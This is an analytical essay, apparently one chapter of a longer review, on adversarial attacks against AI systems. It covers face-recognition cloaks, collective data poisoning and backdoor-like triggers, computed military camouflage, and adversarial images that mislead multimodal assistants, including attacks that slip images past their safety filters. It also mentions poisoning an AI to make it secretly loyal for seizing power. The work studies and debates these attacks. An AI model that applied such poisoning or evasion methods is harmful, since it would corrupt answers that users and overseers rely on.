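Some recent cloaks have shown high protection in tests. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, which generates eight synthetic pictures of a user's face from one photo and computes a single mask for the user to add to every later photo. Against six recognition models, it hid people in an average of 85% to 88% of searches in one dataset and about 81% in another. The models had not trained on FaceCloak's masks, so these results are for the static game. Reusing one mask also gives up Fawkes's precaution against an operator that estimates the pattern and subtracts it from every photo.

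Many published protection rates also come from unrealistic tests. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined how 13 published methods measure protection. Deployed face recognition systems find the eyes, nose and mouth, turn and scale the face to a standard position, then crop it. Among the methods published after 2021 whose evaluation the team could read, none did this, and they instead shrank the whole photo or cropped a rough box around the face.

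The team scored the same protected photos both ways, using a standard perturbation and one from its earlier work that concentrates the changes where they matter most, mainly on the face. It then recomputed both perturbations with the alignment step included in the optimisation, as LowKey had done in 2021. The table gives the average share of photos that the system failed to match to the person.

| Perturbation | Four older models, whole photo | Four older models, aligned face | Three newer models, whole photo | Three newer models, aligned face |
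|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Standard, computed with alignment | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Concentrated | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| Concentrated, computed with alignment | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

Resizing caused most of the loss of protection, and cropping itself caused little. A face in an aligned crop is larger than in a shrunken whole photo, so the system samples its pixels at different positions. The standard perturbation was so closely tuned to one pixel grid that shifting the grid by half a pixel reduced its effectiveness by up to 55.5 percentage points on one model.

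The same gap appeared on commercial services. The usual test had predicted that the standard perturbation would protect 72% of photos, but it protected 13% on Face++ and 8% on Amazon's service. Computing the perturbations with alignment raised protection on Face++ by 27 points for one perturbation and 43 for the other. Part of the recent failure therefore comes from poor design, which toolmakers can fix.

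The table also gives some idea of how well cloaks work against newer models. All the perturbations came from models dating from 2016 to 2019. On aligned faces, moving to the newer models cut the concentrated perturbation's protection from 86.0% to 35.1%, but the better-designed version's protection fell only from 98.2% to 83.9%. Careful design seems to slow the decline considerably. However, none of these models had trained on cloaked images, and retraining completely removed the protection of Fawkes and LowKey.

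*AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) re-tested those two tools on three older recognition models. One of them, ArcFace, matched two different photos of the same person 90.5% of the time when neither was cloaked. Cloaking one photo with Fawkes at its highest setting cut this to 56.5%, and LowKey cut it to 12.2%. LowKey can evidently still work five years later against an operator that never updates its model. But ArcFace matched LowKey photos to their own uncloaked originals 97.4% of the time, which matters if an operator already holds the original.

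### Filtering the photo and cloaking the query

Operators can also try to clean a picture before recognition. *AEGIS* (2025), which presents a cloak for 3D models of people's faces, tested it against 49 transformations, including blurring filters, compression and AI tools that restore damaged faces. Face restoration removed the visible traces of the cloak, but the recognition system still couldn't identify anyone protected by the stronger version. Even after the most successful denoising methods, the system identified only 3.3% of them. A fainter version of the cloak failed 4.8% of the time on average. This is good evidence that ordinary image processing doesn't necessarily remove a cloak, but an operator can avoid having to remove it by retraining its model on cloaked faces.

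More simply, an operator can leave the recognition model unchanged, cloak its own photo of the person, and search with the cloaked copy. AuraMask, built by Lagogiannis and colleagues, makes cloaks that look like Instagram filters. In tests of three of its filters built to mislead two models at once, ArcFace matched 94% to 97% of pairs when both photos of a person carried the same filter. Using different filters on the two photos protected the person only sometimes. One combination lowered the match rate to 6%, while another left it at 90%. AuraMask comes with 40 filter styles, so an operator could try each one on its street photo. Lagogiannis and colleagues suggest that users might one day apply a new filter to every picture, but say the security of this scheme still needs testing.

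*Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in earlier cloaks. Those tools move the embeddings of a person's photos away from that of her real face but leave them close to one another, so someone who finds one cloaked photo can use it to find the rest. Protego learns a separate cloak for each user, fits it to the pose of the face in each photo and pushes the embeddings of her protected photos apart. The team tested it with photos of 20 celebrities in a database of about 41,000 pictures. Without cloaking, searches found 71.7% of a person's photos. With Protego, they found at most 1.1% when only the query or only the stored photos were cloaked, and 18.1% when both were.

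Protego was tested mainly on a version of AdaFace, a newer recognition method than ArcFace. Three of the surrogate models shared that version's architecture and training data, which probably made transfer easier than it would be against an unknown company's system. Protego makes a separate cloak for each user, which is a step towards the individual variation that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues thought might resist retraining. But its code is public, so an operator could make cloaks for thousands of celebrities and train on those.

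## The case that attacking AI systems can be legitimate resistance

When a company retrains its face recognition model so that cloaks stop working, researchers call the model more robust, meaning it gives the right output more often on perturbed inputs. But a woman who cloaked her photos to avoid recognition is worse off. Some researchers argue from cases like hers that robustness isn't neutral, because it benefits whoever operates the model, and the people the model is used to watch or sort may have good reasons to want it to fail.

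### Safe from whom?

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, with face recognition as their main example. They borrowed the idea of legibility from the political scientist James C. Scott, who described how states replaced complicated local customs, such as naming and land tenure, with standard records that officials could read from a distance. Face recognition similarly turns a photo of a protest into a list of names. The people on the list seldom had a say in whether to build the system. In early 2020, people who wanted to opt out of Clearview's database had to send the company a picture of their government ID.

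Security researchers usually call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues objected that the agency never said whom the systems should be safe from. A face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so hardening it against robbers also hardens it against protesters.

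Hardening can also block people who want to investigate a model. Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a model was trained on a particular record. Someone could use it to find out whether a face recognition company trained its model on her photo, which might help her sue the company. Other attacks could help applicants learn whether a secret credit model makes decisions based on race or gender.

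Albert and colleagues also described how a contest between protesters and a surveillance state might escalate. Protesters wear masks, and the state adopts models that can recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to patterned clothing and printed glasses, and the state identifies them by their irises or their walk instead. The story was a warning to engineers, but it is also an argument against the protesters' tactics, because iris and gait recognition would expose people who never wore a disguise. That argument is weaker if the state would have adopted those methods anyway.

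### What researchers assume about attackers

In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) looked in specialists' own statements for why so few of them build attacks to protect people. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms.

The team searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for strings such as "adversar", "robust" and "poison". This gave 154 papers, and the team kept the 91 that dealt with attacks on how models function or with defences against them. Of these, 88 had impact statements. All four team members coded the 16 papers that the conference chose as spotlights, and two coded each of the rest. They discussed disagreements until they agreed. The table shows how many statements made each of two assumptions.

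| Assumption | Made it | Did not | Unclear or not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is good whatever the system is for | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

Of the 46 statements that took a position on attackers, 83% treated them as bad. About half of the 88 statements mentioned some negative impact, most often that someone might misuse a published attack. Only 13 named a harm to society other than a security problem, and only five considered the ethics of doing the research itself. Military funders had supported 32 of the 91 papers. The team thought this money could influence which problems researchers choose, but didn't claim that it decided the results.

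The people who coded the statements were also making the argument, and three of the four had already published versions of it. Their evidence comes from one conference in one year. Of the 88 statements, 58 mainly restated their papers' conclusions, which suggests that many authors were just meeting a requirement. Someone who hurriedly writes that robustness will make self-driving cars safer may never have thought about surveillance. So the counts are weak evidence that researchers would defend robust surveillance if asked, and better evidence that the question seldom came up.

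### Changing a system from outside

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, proposed a general approach to building such attacks. Protective optimization technologies, or POTs, let people outside a system change its inputs to offset harms that its owner ignores. A navigation app, for example, may fill a small town with traffic by sending its users along fast routes. Research on algorithmic fairness mostly asks the owner to correct such problems, but the owner may not know about them, may be unable to afford a remedy, or may profit from leaving them unfixed.

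Write x for the inputs the system would normally receive and x′ for the inputs after people have changed them. The designer of a POT looks for an x′ that

keeps the cost C(x → x′) low and makes the benefit B(θ\*) high, where θ\* is the θ that maximises U(x′, θ).

θ stands for the system's settings, U for the owner's gain and B for the benefit to the people affected. The owner keeps optimising for itself throughout, and the POT changes the data so that the owner's best choice harms people less. This is the same nested problem that makes poisoning hard to compute.

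One of the paper's two worked examples concerns a bank that decides on loans with a model trained on past ones. The model wrongly refuses some people who have little money in their accounts but would have repaid. In the POT, volunteers take out and repay loans chosen to correct this when the bank retrains. The software chooses the loans in four steps:

1. Identify the target group, the applicants with little money whom the model wrongly refuses.
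2. List loans that volunteers could plausibly take out and that the current model would approve.
3. Add each candidate loan to the training data, retrain a copy of the model, and score the result. The score improves as errors on the target group fall, and worsens if decisions about other applicants change.
4. Pick the best-scoring loans, up to a fixed number.

Kulynych and colleagues simulated this with a German dataset of 1,000 loans, using 800 of them to train the model. Adding ten loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrong refusals in the target group by nine, or by seven when other customers' loans also arrived before retraining. Wrong refusals outside the group did not change on average.

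But the model also approved more people who would not repay, and these errors rose sharply starting with the seventh added loan. The bank loses money on such loans, and the borrowers may end up worse off than if it had refused them. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledged both problems. The simulation also gave the volunteers the bank's training data, and the dataset was tiny. At a bank with 800,000 past loans, volunteers would have to add 10,000 to reach the same share.

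### How a small group can steer a model

In algorithmic collective action, people who supply a platform with data agree to change that data in the same way so that the trained model behaves as they want. Freelancers might all add an unusual formatting mark (the signal) to their résumés so that the platform's model learns to associate it with a skill that gets people hired (the target label). In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large such a group has to be to succeed.

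The main result for this strategy uses four quantities:

- α is the group's share of the people supplying data.
- ξ (xi) is an upper limit on how common the signal is in ordinary data.
- Δ (delta) is the largest gap, among data carrying the signal, between the probability of the most likely label and that of the target label before the group acts. It is at most 1.
- S is the group's success, the probability that the trained model gives the target label to a randomly chosen person's data once the signal is added.

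If members can change both their data and its label, and the platform trains the best possible classifier, then

S ≥ 1 − ξ × Δ × (1 − α)/α.

The classifier gives a marked résumé the label that is most common among similar résumés in its training data. The group supplies a share α of that data, all marked and all carrying the target label. Marked résumés from everyone else make up at most (1 − α) × ξ of the data. The group therefore only has to outnumber other people's marked résumés, however many unmarked ones there are.

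Suppose one ordinary résumé in 1,000 already has the mark, and take the worst case, Δ = 1. A group of 1% is then guaranteed a success rate of at least 1 − 0.001 × 0.99/0.01, or about 90%. A group of 0.1% is guaranteed almost nothing. But if the 0.1% group picks a mark that appears on only one résumé in 100,000, its guarantee rises to 99%, so choosing a rarer mark can help more than recruiting ten times as many people.

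Real classifiers make errors, and a 2024 revision by Hardt and colleagues corrected how the result depends on the classifier's error, ε. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the theorem, which replaces Δ with (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, the guarantee in the first example drops from 90% to 85%.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a language model that tagged each one with up to ten IT skills. They put a rarely used dash after every 20 words and changed the label to the target skill. Altering fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés, or under 0.5%, was enough to reliably control the model's output.

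When members could change only the text, the group had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, the model listed the target skill but did not reliably rank it first. This text-only result is probably the better guide to practice, since workers often can't choose the label a platform attaches to their data.

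People also have to want to join. If taking part imposes a burden c, and outsiders get a fraction γ of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when the group's success rate S is greater than c/(1 − γ). With a burden of 0.2 and outsiders getting half the benefit, the group must already succeed more than 40% of the time before a self-interested person would join. Early members therefore need some other reason, such as solidarity or payment.

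### Newer tests

*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) tested how well collective action works on models trained with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person. At each training step, the software caps how much each record can change the model and then adds random noise. The cap also limits the influence of each member of a group, and the noise partly hides the change they are all pushing for. On several datasets, private training weakened the group's influence. Companies adopt differential privacy for their users' benefit, yet it takes away some of those users' power to change the model. This is good evidence that a defence can favour companies over users even when nobody intends it to.

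*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) found that a group's success depends on its absolute size as well as its share of a platform's users. It concluded that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. A likely reason is that 1% of a huge platform's users is a lot of people, who can pool their data to work out which changes will succeed.

Both strategies above depend on the platform retraining its model. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) presents a strategy that doesn't, in which users who can only send inputs to a finished model coordinate perturbations that make it more accurate and fairer. Technically this is evasion, but the perturbations correct the model's errors instead of causing them.

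### Who decides which system is unjust?

Poison Fountain, a project that feeds poisoned text to AI companies' crawlers, shows why it is hard to decide when attacking an AI system is legitimate. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's website as calling machine intelligence "a threat to the human species". The poisoned text includes code with logic errors, so if the attack worked, programmers who rely on AI tools would get worse code because a few anonymous people had decided these tools should not exist. If a sincere belief that a system is harmful were enough to justify an attack, almost any attack would be justified.

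Defenders can reply that the system's owner already decides without a vote. Kulynych and colleagues add that affected people understand the harm to themselves better than the owner does. This is a strong reason to let someone hide her own face, but a much weaker reason to let her decide what millions of strangers' software should do.

Defenders also compare data poisoning to civil disobedience, as in an article that Stuff (2026) republished from The Conversation. One of its examples is Rosa Parks, whose refusal to go to the back of a bus in Alabama led tens of thousands of Black residents to boycott the buses for 13 months. Parks acted in public and was arrested, so everyone could judge her action, and the boycott showed how many people agreed with her. But poisoners mostly stay anonymous, and poison works best when nobody notices it. Secrecy is easier to defend for a dissident who risks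 arrest than for a campaign that claims to speak for the public.

Some supporters set narrower limits. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), which covers disguising a writer's style with lookalike letters, describes data poisoning as an approximate response to the exploitation of people's data. It supports nonviolent resistance and rejects vigilantism. Wilkowski is more sceptical and doubts that poisoning counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. For example, tricking a search engine into describing an imaginary cat may embarrass Google, but it doesn't get artists paid for their work.

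People will also disagree about which way to push a system. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) considers it inevitable that campaigns with different goals will target the same one. If two groups of equal size use the same signal but want different labels, a theorem by Battiloro and colleagues subtracts a further 1 from each group's guaranteed success, which leaves no guarantee for either. If one group is much larger, it will probably win, whether or not its cause is better. Kulynych and colleagues conceded that in an arms race between POTs, the people with the most knowledge and money are likely to have the most effective ones.

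### Costs to third parties

Collective action can also hurt people who have no part in the dispute. If a dash makes any résumé look like a web developer's, it helps people who can't build a website while hurting clients and any honest web developers who don't know the trick.

The second worked example in the POTs paper has a similar problem. The navigation app Waze sent drivers through Leonia, New Jersey, a town near a bridge into New York, to avoid the highway. Kulynych and colleagues calculated which streets the town should slow down, for instance with speed bumps or lower limits, so that the detour would no longer save time. In their model, Waze normally starts routing drivers through Leonia when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town makes trips along the chosen streets take 25% longer, Waze doesn't send drivers there until highway traffic slows to 26 miles per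 hour. But residents' trips also take longer, and some of the traffic probably moves to other towns.

Al-Maliki and colleagues count an attack as serving the social good only if it introduces no new kinds of harm to society. The Leonia plan could pass that test because it moves an existing harm to the next town instead of creating a new kind. A better test might also depend on who is harmed. A bank that loses money on bad loans at least chose to use the model, whereas the next town had no part in the decision.

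Some campaigns do little harm to bystanders. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that when users changed their playlists together to influence a platform's recommendations, other users' recommendations stayed largely the same. However, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) warns that collective action more generally may make recommendations less accurate. Its test assumed that 80% of the users who liked popular books would take part, which few real campaigns could achieve.

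### The same licence for wrongdoers

Propagandists, fraudsters and armies can use these methods too. A mark that makes a model return a chosen label is technically a backdoor, regardless of who plants it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found content from the propaganda network Pravda in Common Crawl, a web archive that AI developers use for training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers how someone might poison an advanced AI system to make it secretly loyal to them, then use it to seize power. Military lawyers have also discussed poisoning as a tactic, according to Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026).

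Some researchers refuse to endorse poisoning for any purpose. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether poisoned datasets could mislead AI systems that do scientific research. The researchers kept the poisoned data off the public internet and wrote that they do not advocate such poisoning "under any circumstances", because it could enable scientific fraud on an industrial scale.

The obvious reply is that a justification covers an attack's purpose and effects, not the technique. A protester's right to wear a mask doesn't extend to a robber, and robbers will wear masks whether or not they have the right. This works as an ethical argument, but it doesn't tell engineers what to build, because a model can't detect the purpose behind a perturbation. Making a public chatbot harder to poison mostly protects its users, while making a police camera harder to fool mostly protects the police,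 though perhaps also the victims of the people they are looking for.

One of the NeurIPS papers pointed out that any technique for improving robustness also works in harmful applications. Researchers who publish a defence can't control who adopts it, but a company that sells and maintains a system can choose its customers. Albert and colleagues' 2020 paper therefore asked vendors to turn away governments with poor human rights records and to refuse to harden systems against people such as protesters. The paper based these proposals on efforts to restrain the spyware industry, and admitted that voluntary rules there had done little to stop determined governments.

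## The case for robust models, from military camouflage to fraud

A protester who hides her face from a police camera exploits the same weakness as a seller who gets a shopping assistant to recommend a bad watch. Many people who build or depend on AI systems therefore conclude that a model is unsafe if anyone can fool it, whatever the motive. Critics answer that a robust model serves whoever operates it. But people who don't operate any models also need some of them to be right.

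Armed forces, AI laboratories and companies that run content filters all have reasons to want robust models. Armed forces are unusual in also wanting to fool the enemy's models. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes computed camouflage as a possible capability for friendly forces and a threat in enemy hands. It also presents its patterns as a way for armed forces to look for weaknesses in their own detectors.

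### Hiding a plane from a detector

Military drones collect far more footage than people can easily watch. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* describes a common solution: an automatic detector scans the footage and passes what it finds to a human operator, who confirms or rejects each detection. If the detector misses a plane, the operator doesn't get to judge it, so the plane's owner only has to fool the detector.

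Ordinary camouflage, such as a net or mottled paint, makes a vehicle blend into the ground for both people and cameras, and a decoy such as an inflatable tank draws fire away from real targets. A computed pattern, by contrast, can be bright and obvious to a person, and it works by causing errors in a model. *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (Wise and Plested, 2022) argued that traditional camouflage is impractical for hiding aircraft and other large mobile equipment from automatic detection. Nets take time to put up, and a covered plane may still have the outline of a plane.

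The TNO team computed patches against YOLOv2, a widely used detector, and pasted them onto planes in 850 aerial images. The table shows average precision, a score that combines how many planes the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The team treated the detector's results on the unaltered images as the correct answers, so the score without a patch is 100% by definition. Patch sizes are relative to a box drawn around the plane.

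| Patch | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the plane, a fifth of the box's width and height | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| On the plane, a tenth of the box's width and height | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Beside the plane, a fifth of the box's width and height | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The noise column shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the plane. For the larger patch, covering accounts for about half of the drop. The smaller patch hides almost nothing, so nearly all of its effect comes from the computed pattern. The same pattern worked on different types of plane, which would make it practical to print in bulk. Duller colours weakened it considerably, and two small patches did no better than one.

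The team ran these tests entirely on a computer but expected a printed patch to work about as well, because the patterns were computed to survive rotation, noise and changes of contrast. Later teams tried printing them.

### Printed patterns on real vehicles

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patterns on and around three real cars. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and the other was three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

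The detector, YOLOv3, scores how likely it is that each possible object is there. In the street, the roof sheets cut the cars' average scores by 66% to 80%. In the car park, the cut ranged from 25% for a white car in the sun to 79% for a blue car in the shade. The strips had done better than the roof sheets in computer tests but did worse outdoors, where they cut the white car's score by only 25%. In one frame from the car park, two cars that had scored above 0.9 fell to 0.32 and 0.40, too low to count as detections at a threshold of 0.5.

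The test favoured the people hiding the cars, because they had complete access to the detector and computed the patterns on pictures of the same street and car park taken from the same heights. They printed no random patterns for comparison. On a computer, random roof patterns alone had lowered scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, so some of the outdoor drop may come from covering the roof.

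Woo and Lee (2026) used the same patch designs and type of detector in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. In tests on a computer, patterns computed without simulated weather cut average precision from 56% to between 6% and 11%, and random patterns cut it to between 20% and 40%. The paper's outdoor scores are identical to those of Du and colleagues, so they aren't a second field test.

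*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test in the Californian desert, led by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The team fixed a printed patch 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and laid others along its route. A drone followed the Jeep, mostly at about 120 metres, and the team ran four versions of a detector on the 22 video sequences they collected.

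The patches worked well in computer tests. The larger one cut average precision from 0.45 to zero for a version of the detector trained on aerial photos of cars, and from 0.71 to 0.02 for one trained on drone pictures of a military vehicle. In the desert, however, the team couldn't find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. Printing alone didn't explain the failure, because the same sheets confused the detector when someone photographed them up close with a phone.

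Hartnett and colleagues suspected that scale was the main problem. They had computed some of the patches on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponded to a square 48 metres across. The printed version was about a fortieth of that width. The patches were also extremely sensitive to size. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size, with the rest of the picture unchanged, eliminated its effect.

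This probably explains much of the difference between the two field tests. Du and colleagues matched each pattern to its printed size and the camera's height, while Hartnett and colleagues did not design most of their patches to survive resizing. A printed pattern can evidently weaken a known detector at a known distance, but an army hiding a truck from an enemy drone usually doesn't know the detector or the distance. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated, though they had tested only a few detectors, trained with few resources.

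### Distance, angle and light

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used a simulator to vary one viewing condition at a time. They began with how much of a pattern a camera can record. If the pattern has R points along one side, that side is s metres long, and each pixel of the photo covers g metres of ground, then the number of points that fall within one pixel is

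ρ = R × g / s.

For a decal with 256 points along a two-metre side and a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres, ρ is about 7.2. The decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the photo, and the camera averages away any finer detail. If the drone climbs, g increases and more of the pattern disappears.

The table shows how often one model missed vehicles with the decal that it had outlined acceptably without it. The height figures come only from cameras pointed almost straight down.

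| Viewing condition | Share of vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 metres up | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 metres up | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 metres up | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 metres up | 3.6% |
| Within 10° of straight down | 28.9% |
| 20° to 30° from straight down | 17.2% |
| 40° to 50° from straight down | 4.0% |
| 60° to 70° from straight down | 0% |

Light mattered less, with success ranging from 10.8% in the evening to 17.4% in the morning. The test set had only three vehicles, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

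The model in the table labels every pixel as vehicle or background. Detectors, which draw boxes around objects, were much harder to fool. The decal made four of them lose 2.9% to 6.8% of vehicles, and a comparison decal of the same size produced between half and nine-tenths of that effect. Shrestha and colleagues warn that detection results are hard to interpret without such a comparison, which applies to Du and colleagues' outdoor scores too.

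A pattern also gets weaker when it has to work on more than one vehicle. A separate pattern computed for each picture, with no limit on colours, made the model lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single pattern meant for all vehicles made it lose only 6.5% on the same pictures. An army could hardly print a new decal for every view of every truck, so the 6.5% figure is the relevant one.

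Finally, the team printed the decal, put it on two toy cars and photographed them from distances that corresponded to realistic heights. In 21 pairs of photos with and without the decal, the detector found the car every time. This is too few pairs to show whether the simulator's predicted success rate of 12.1% was wrong. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which stays above 5% until p reaches 13.3%. The team estimated that a proper test would need around a hundred pairs.

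Toy cars are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also used them, at 1:24 scale, for what it calls real-world tests. Patterns for soldiers' clothing have to fool human observers as well as models. The patterns in *VFACamou* therefore also have to match the colours of the surroundings, which leaves less freedom to mislead the model.

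### Tyres, black paint and stripes

Armies have tried cruder disguises in the field. Satellite images from August 2023 show car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base. By October 2024, DroneXL (2024) was reporting up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya air base, inside the Arctic Circle.

Russia has not explained the tyres on some of its fighter jets, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. Business Insider noted that some observers had taken them for physical shields. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

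The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated Moore's remarks as confirming the tyres' purpose. Some missiles compare stored pictures of their targets with what their cameras see on approach, and tyres could spoil the match. But the remarks quoted in the press, which Moore introduced as a "classic unclassified example", describe an effect on models and are weaker evidence of what Russian planners intended.

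Ships may have had similar treatment. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reports that around the time Ukraine began firing Storm Shadow cruise missiles, crews blacked out large parts of the hulls of Russian Black Sea Fleet warships with paint that suppresses infrared light. According to the article, they very likely wanted to break up the outline that the missile uses to recognize its target.

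Russia's striped trucks are meant to fool drones. Chapple quotes Todd Humphreys, who says the tactic may be more effective than many people realise. Novak (2026) reports in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, that many people doubt the tactic works because human operators still take part in the key decisions.

Both views could be right about different drones. A person watching the video will spot a zebra-striped truck at once, perhaps sooner than a green one. The stripes can help only if software searches the footage before a person looks at it, or if the drone steers itself for the last part of its flight. They will matter more if Ukraine's drones become more autonomous. There seem to be no public figures on how many drones or missiles these disguises have misled.

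Armies can use all of these disguises without computing anything. This supports Hartnett and colleagues' point about research on computed patches, that an attack is interesting only if nothing simpler works as well. Paint is cheap and doesn't depend on transfer from a surrogate model.

Xataka On pointed out that engineers could retrain detection models on pictures of tyre-covered planes, but that the enemy could then switch to a different object. Because an army can keep changing its disguise, retraining is a weaker answer against military camouflage than against cloaked photos. A military user would prefer a detector that also works on disguises it wasn't trained on.

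### Robust models in war

The US research agency DARPA sought such models through GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), the 2019 programme that Albert and colleagues criticised. GARD looked for defences that would work against broad classes of attack and supported shared software for testing them, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that Hartnett and colleagues used to make their desert patches. A later DARPA programme, SABER, aims to build a team that attacks the US military's own battlefield AI systems to find their weaknesses.

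It is harder to say whether success would be good for anyone outside the military. Camouflage can protect people who have a strong claim to safety. A country under invasion may want to hide its supply trucks from the invader's drones, and a farmer near the front might want to hide a tractor that a drone could mistake for a military vehicle. A detector that nobody can fool would find the trucks and the tractor more easily, and an aggressor can train one as well as a defender can.

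But fragile detectors can also endanger bystanders. Hartnett and colleagues' patches, when they worked, mostly made the detector find objects that weren't there, and a weapon that acts on a false detection may hit whoever is nearby. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* describes earlier work that computed patches to make a classifier label a military ship as civilian. If navies used such patches, their enemies would have reason to stop trusting the civilian label, and real civilian ships would be in more danger. The laws of war similarly allow soldiers to hide but forbid them to kill while posing as civilians.

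No public study seems to have measured whether more robust targeting models spare more bystanders. Even a model that reliably distinguishes a bus from a troop carrier helps the bus passengers only if the operator doesn't want to hit buses. Robustness removes one cause of mistaken killings but doesn't prevent deliberate ones, so the argument for robust models is strongest for an armed force that already tries to avoid civilians.

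### False answers in good faith

The case for robustness is easier to make for AI assistants, because the attack often harms the person who asked the question. People who ask a chatbot whether a news photo is genuine assume that it sees the same picture they do. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. An attacker perturbs a picture so that the model mistakes it for something else, and the model then gives an honest, confident answer about the wrong thing. The ETH Zurich team calls this authority laundering because the attacker's falsehood reaches people with the assistant's reputation behind it.

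Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and tell the truth, and a model under this attack still does both, given what it perceives. More training in honesty or refusal therefore wouldn't help. The attack works better on a trustworthy assistant, because people wouldn't rely on one that often lied.

To find the limits of such attacks, the team imagined an attacker who controls everything the model sees and can show people a different picture. Even this attacker couldn't make a model with access to current news answer "Elon Musk" when asked who died today, because no picture would make that an honest answer. But an attacker who also writes the question could use a truthful answer to mislead people. The attacker could show people a headline about a dead billionaire, show the model a portrait of Musk, and ask, "Who is it?" The model would truthfully name Musk, and readers would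 wrongly conclude that he had died.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the attacks into four families:

- **Narrative manipulation** makes the model assert something false or dangerous, such as that a real event never happened.
- **Identity manipulation** makes the model take one person for another, for instance a celebrity for the suspect in a crime report.
- **Commercial fraud** makes the model recommend the attacker's product or reject a competitor's.
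- **Evasion of safety filters** makes the model accept a picture or a request that its rules forbid.

The team computed the perturbations on open surrogate models with a method known for about ten years. They chose an old method to show how little skill an attacker needs.

In one test, the team perturbed eight photos of well-documented events, including the Moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and asked six models, five times per photo, whether it was authentic. In another, the team perturbed portraits of ten celebrities, each towards the other nine, and asked who was in the picture. The table gives the results for models current in early 2026.

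| Model | Called a real event fake | Failed to name the right person | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (a different version in each test) | 100% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Refuses to identify people | Refuses to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Refuses to identify people | Refuses to identify people |

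It was much easier to hide a person's identity than to make them pass for a specific other person. Letting an assistant look things up may not solve the problem, because reverse image searches on Google, Yandex and Bing made similar mistakes with some of the perturbed pictures.

Wrong answers about medicine could do more direct harm. Five of six models said, in all five tries, that an acne drug known to cause severe birth defects was safe to take in pregnancy. Only Gemini recognised the drug and gave a warning. In a shopping test, every model preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, but they all recommended the cheaper watch after the team perturbed its picture. A seller could do this on a real shopping site just by uploading a perturbed product photo.

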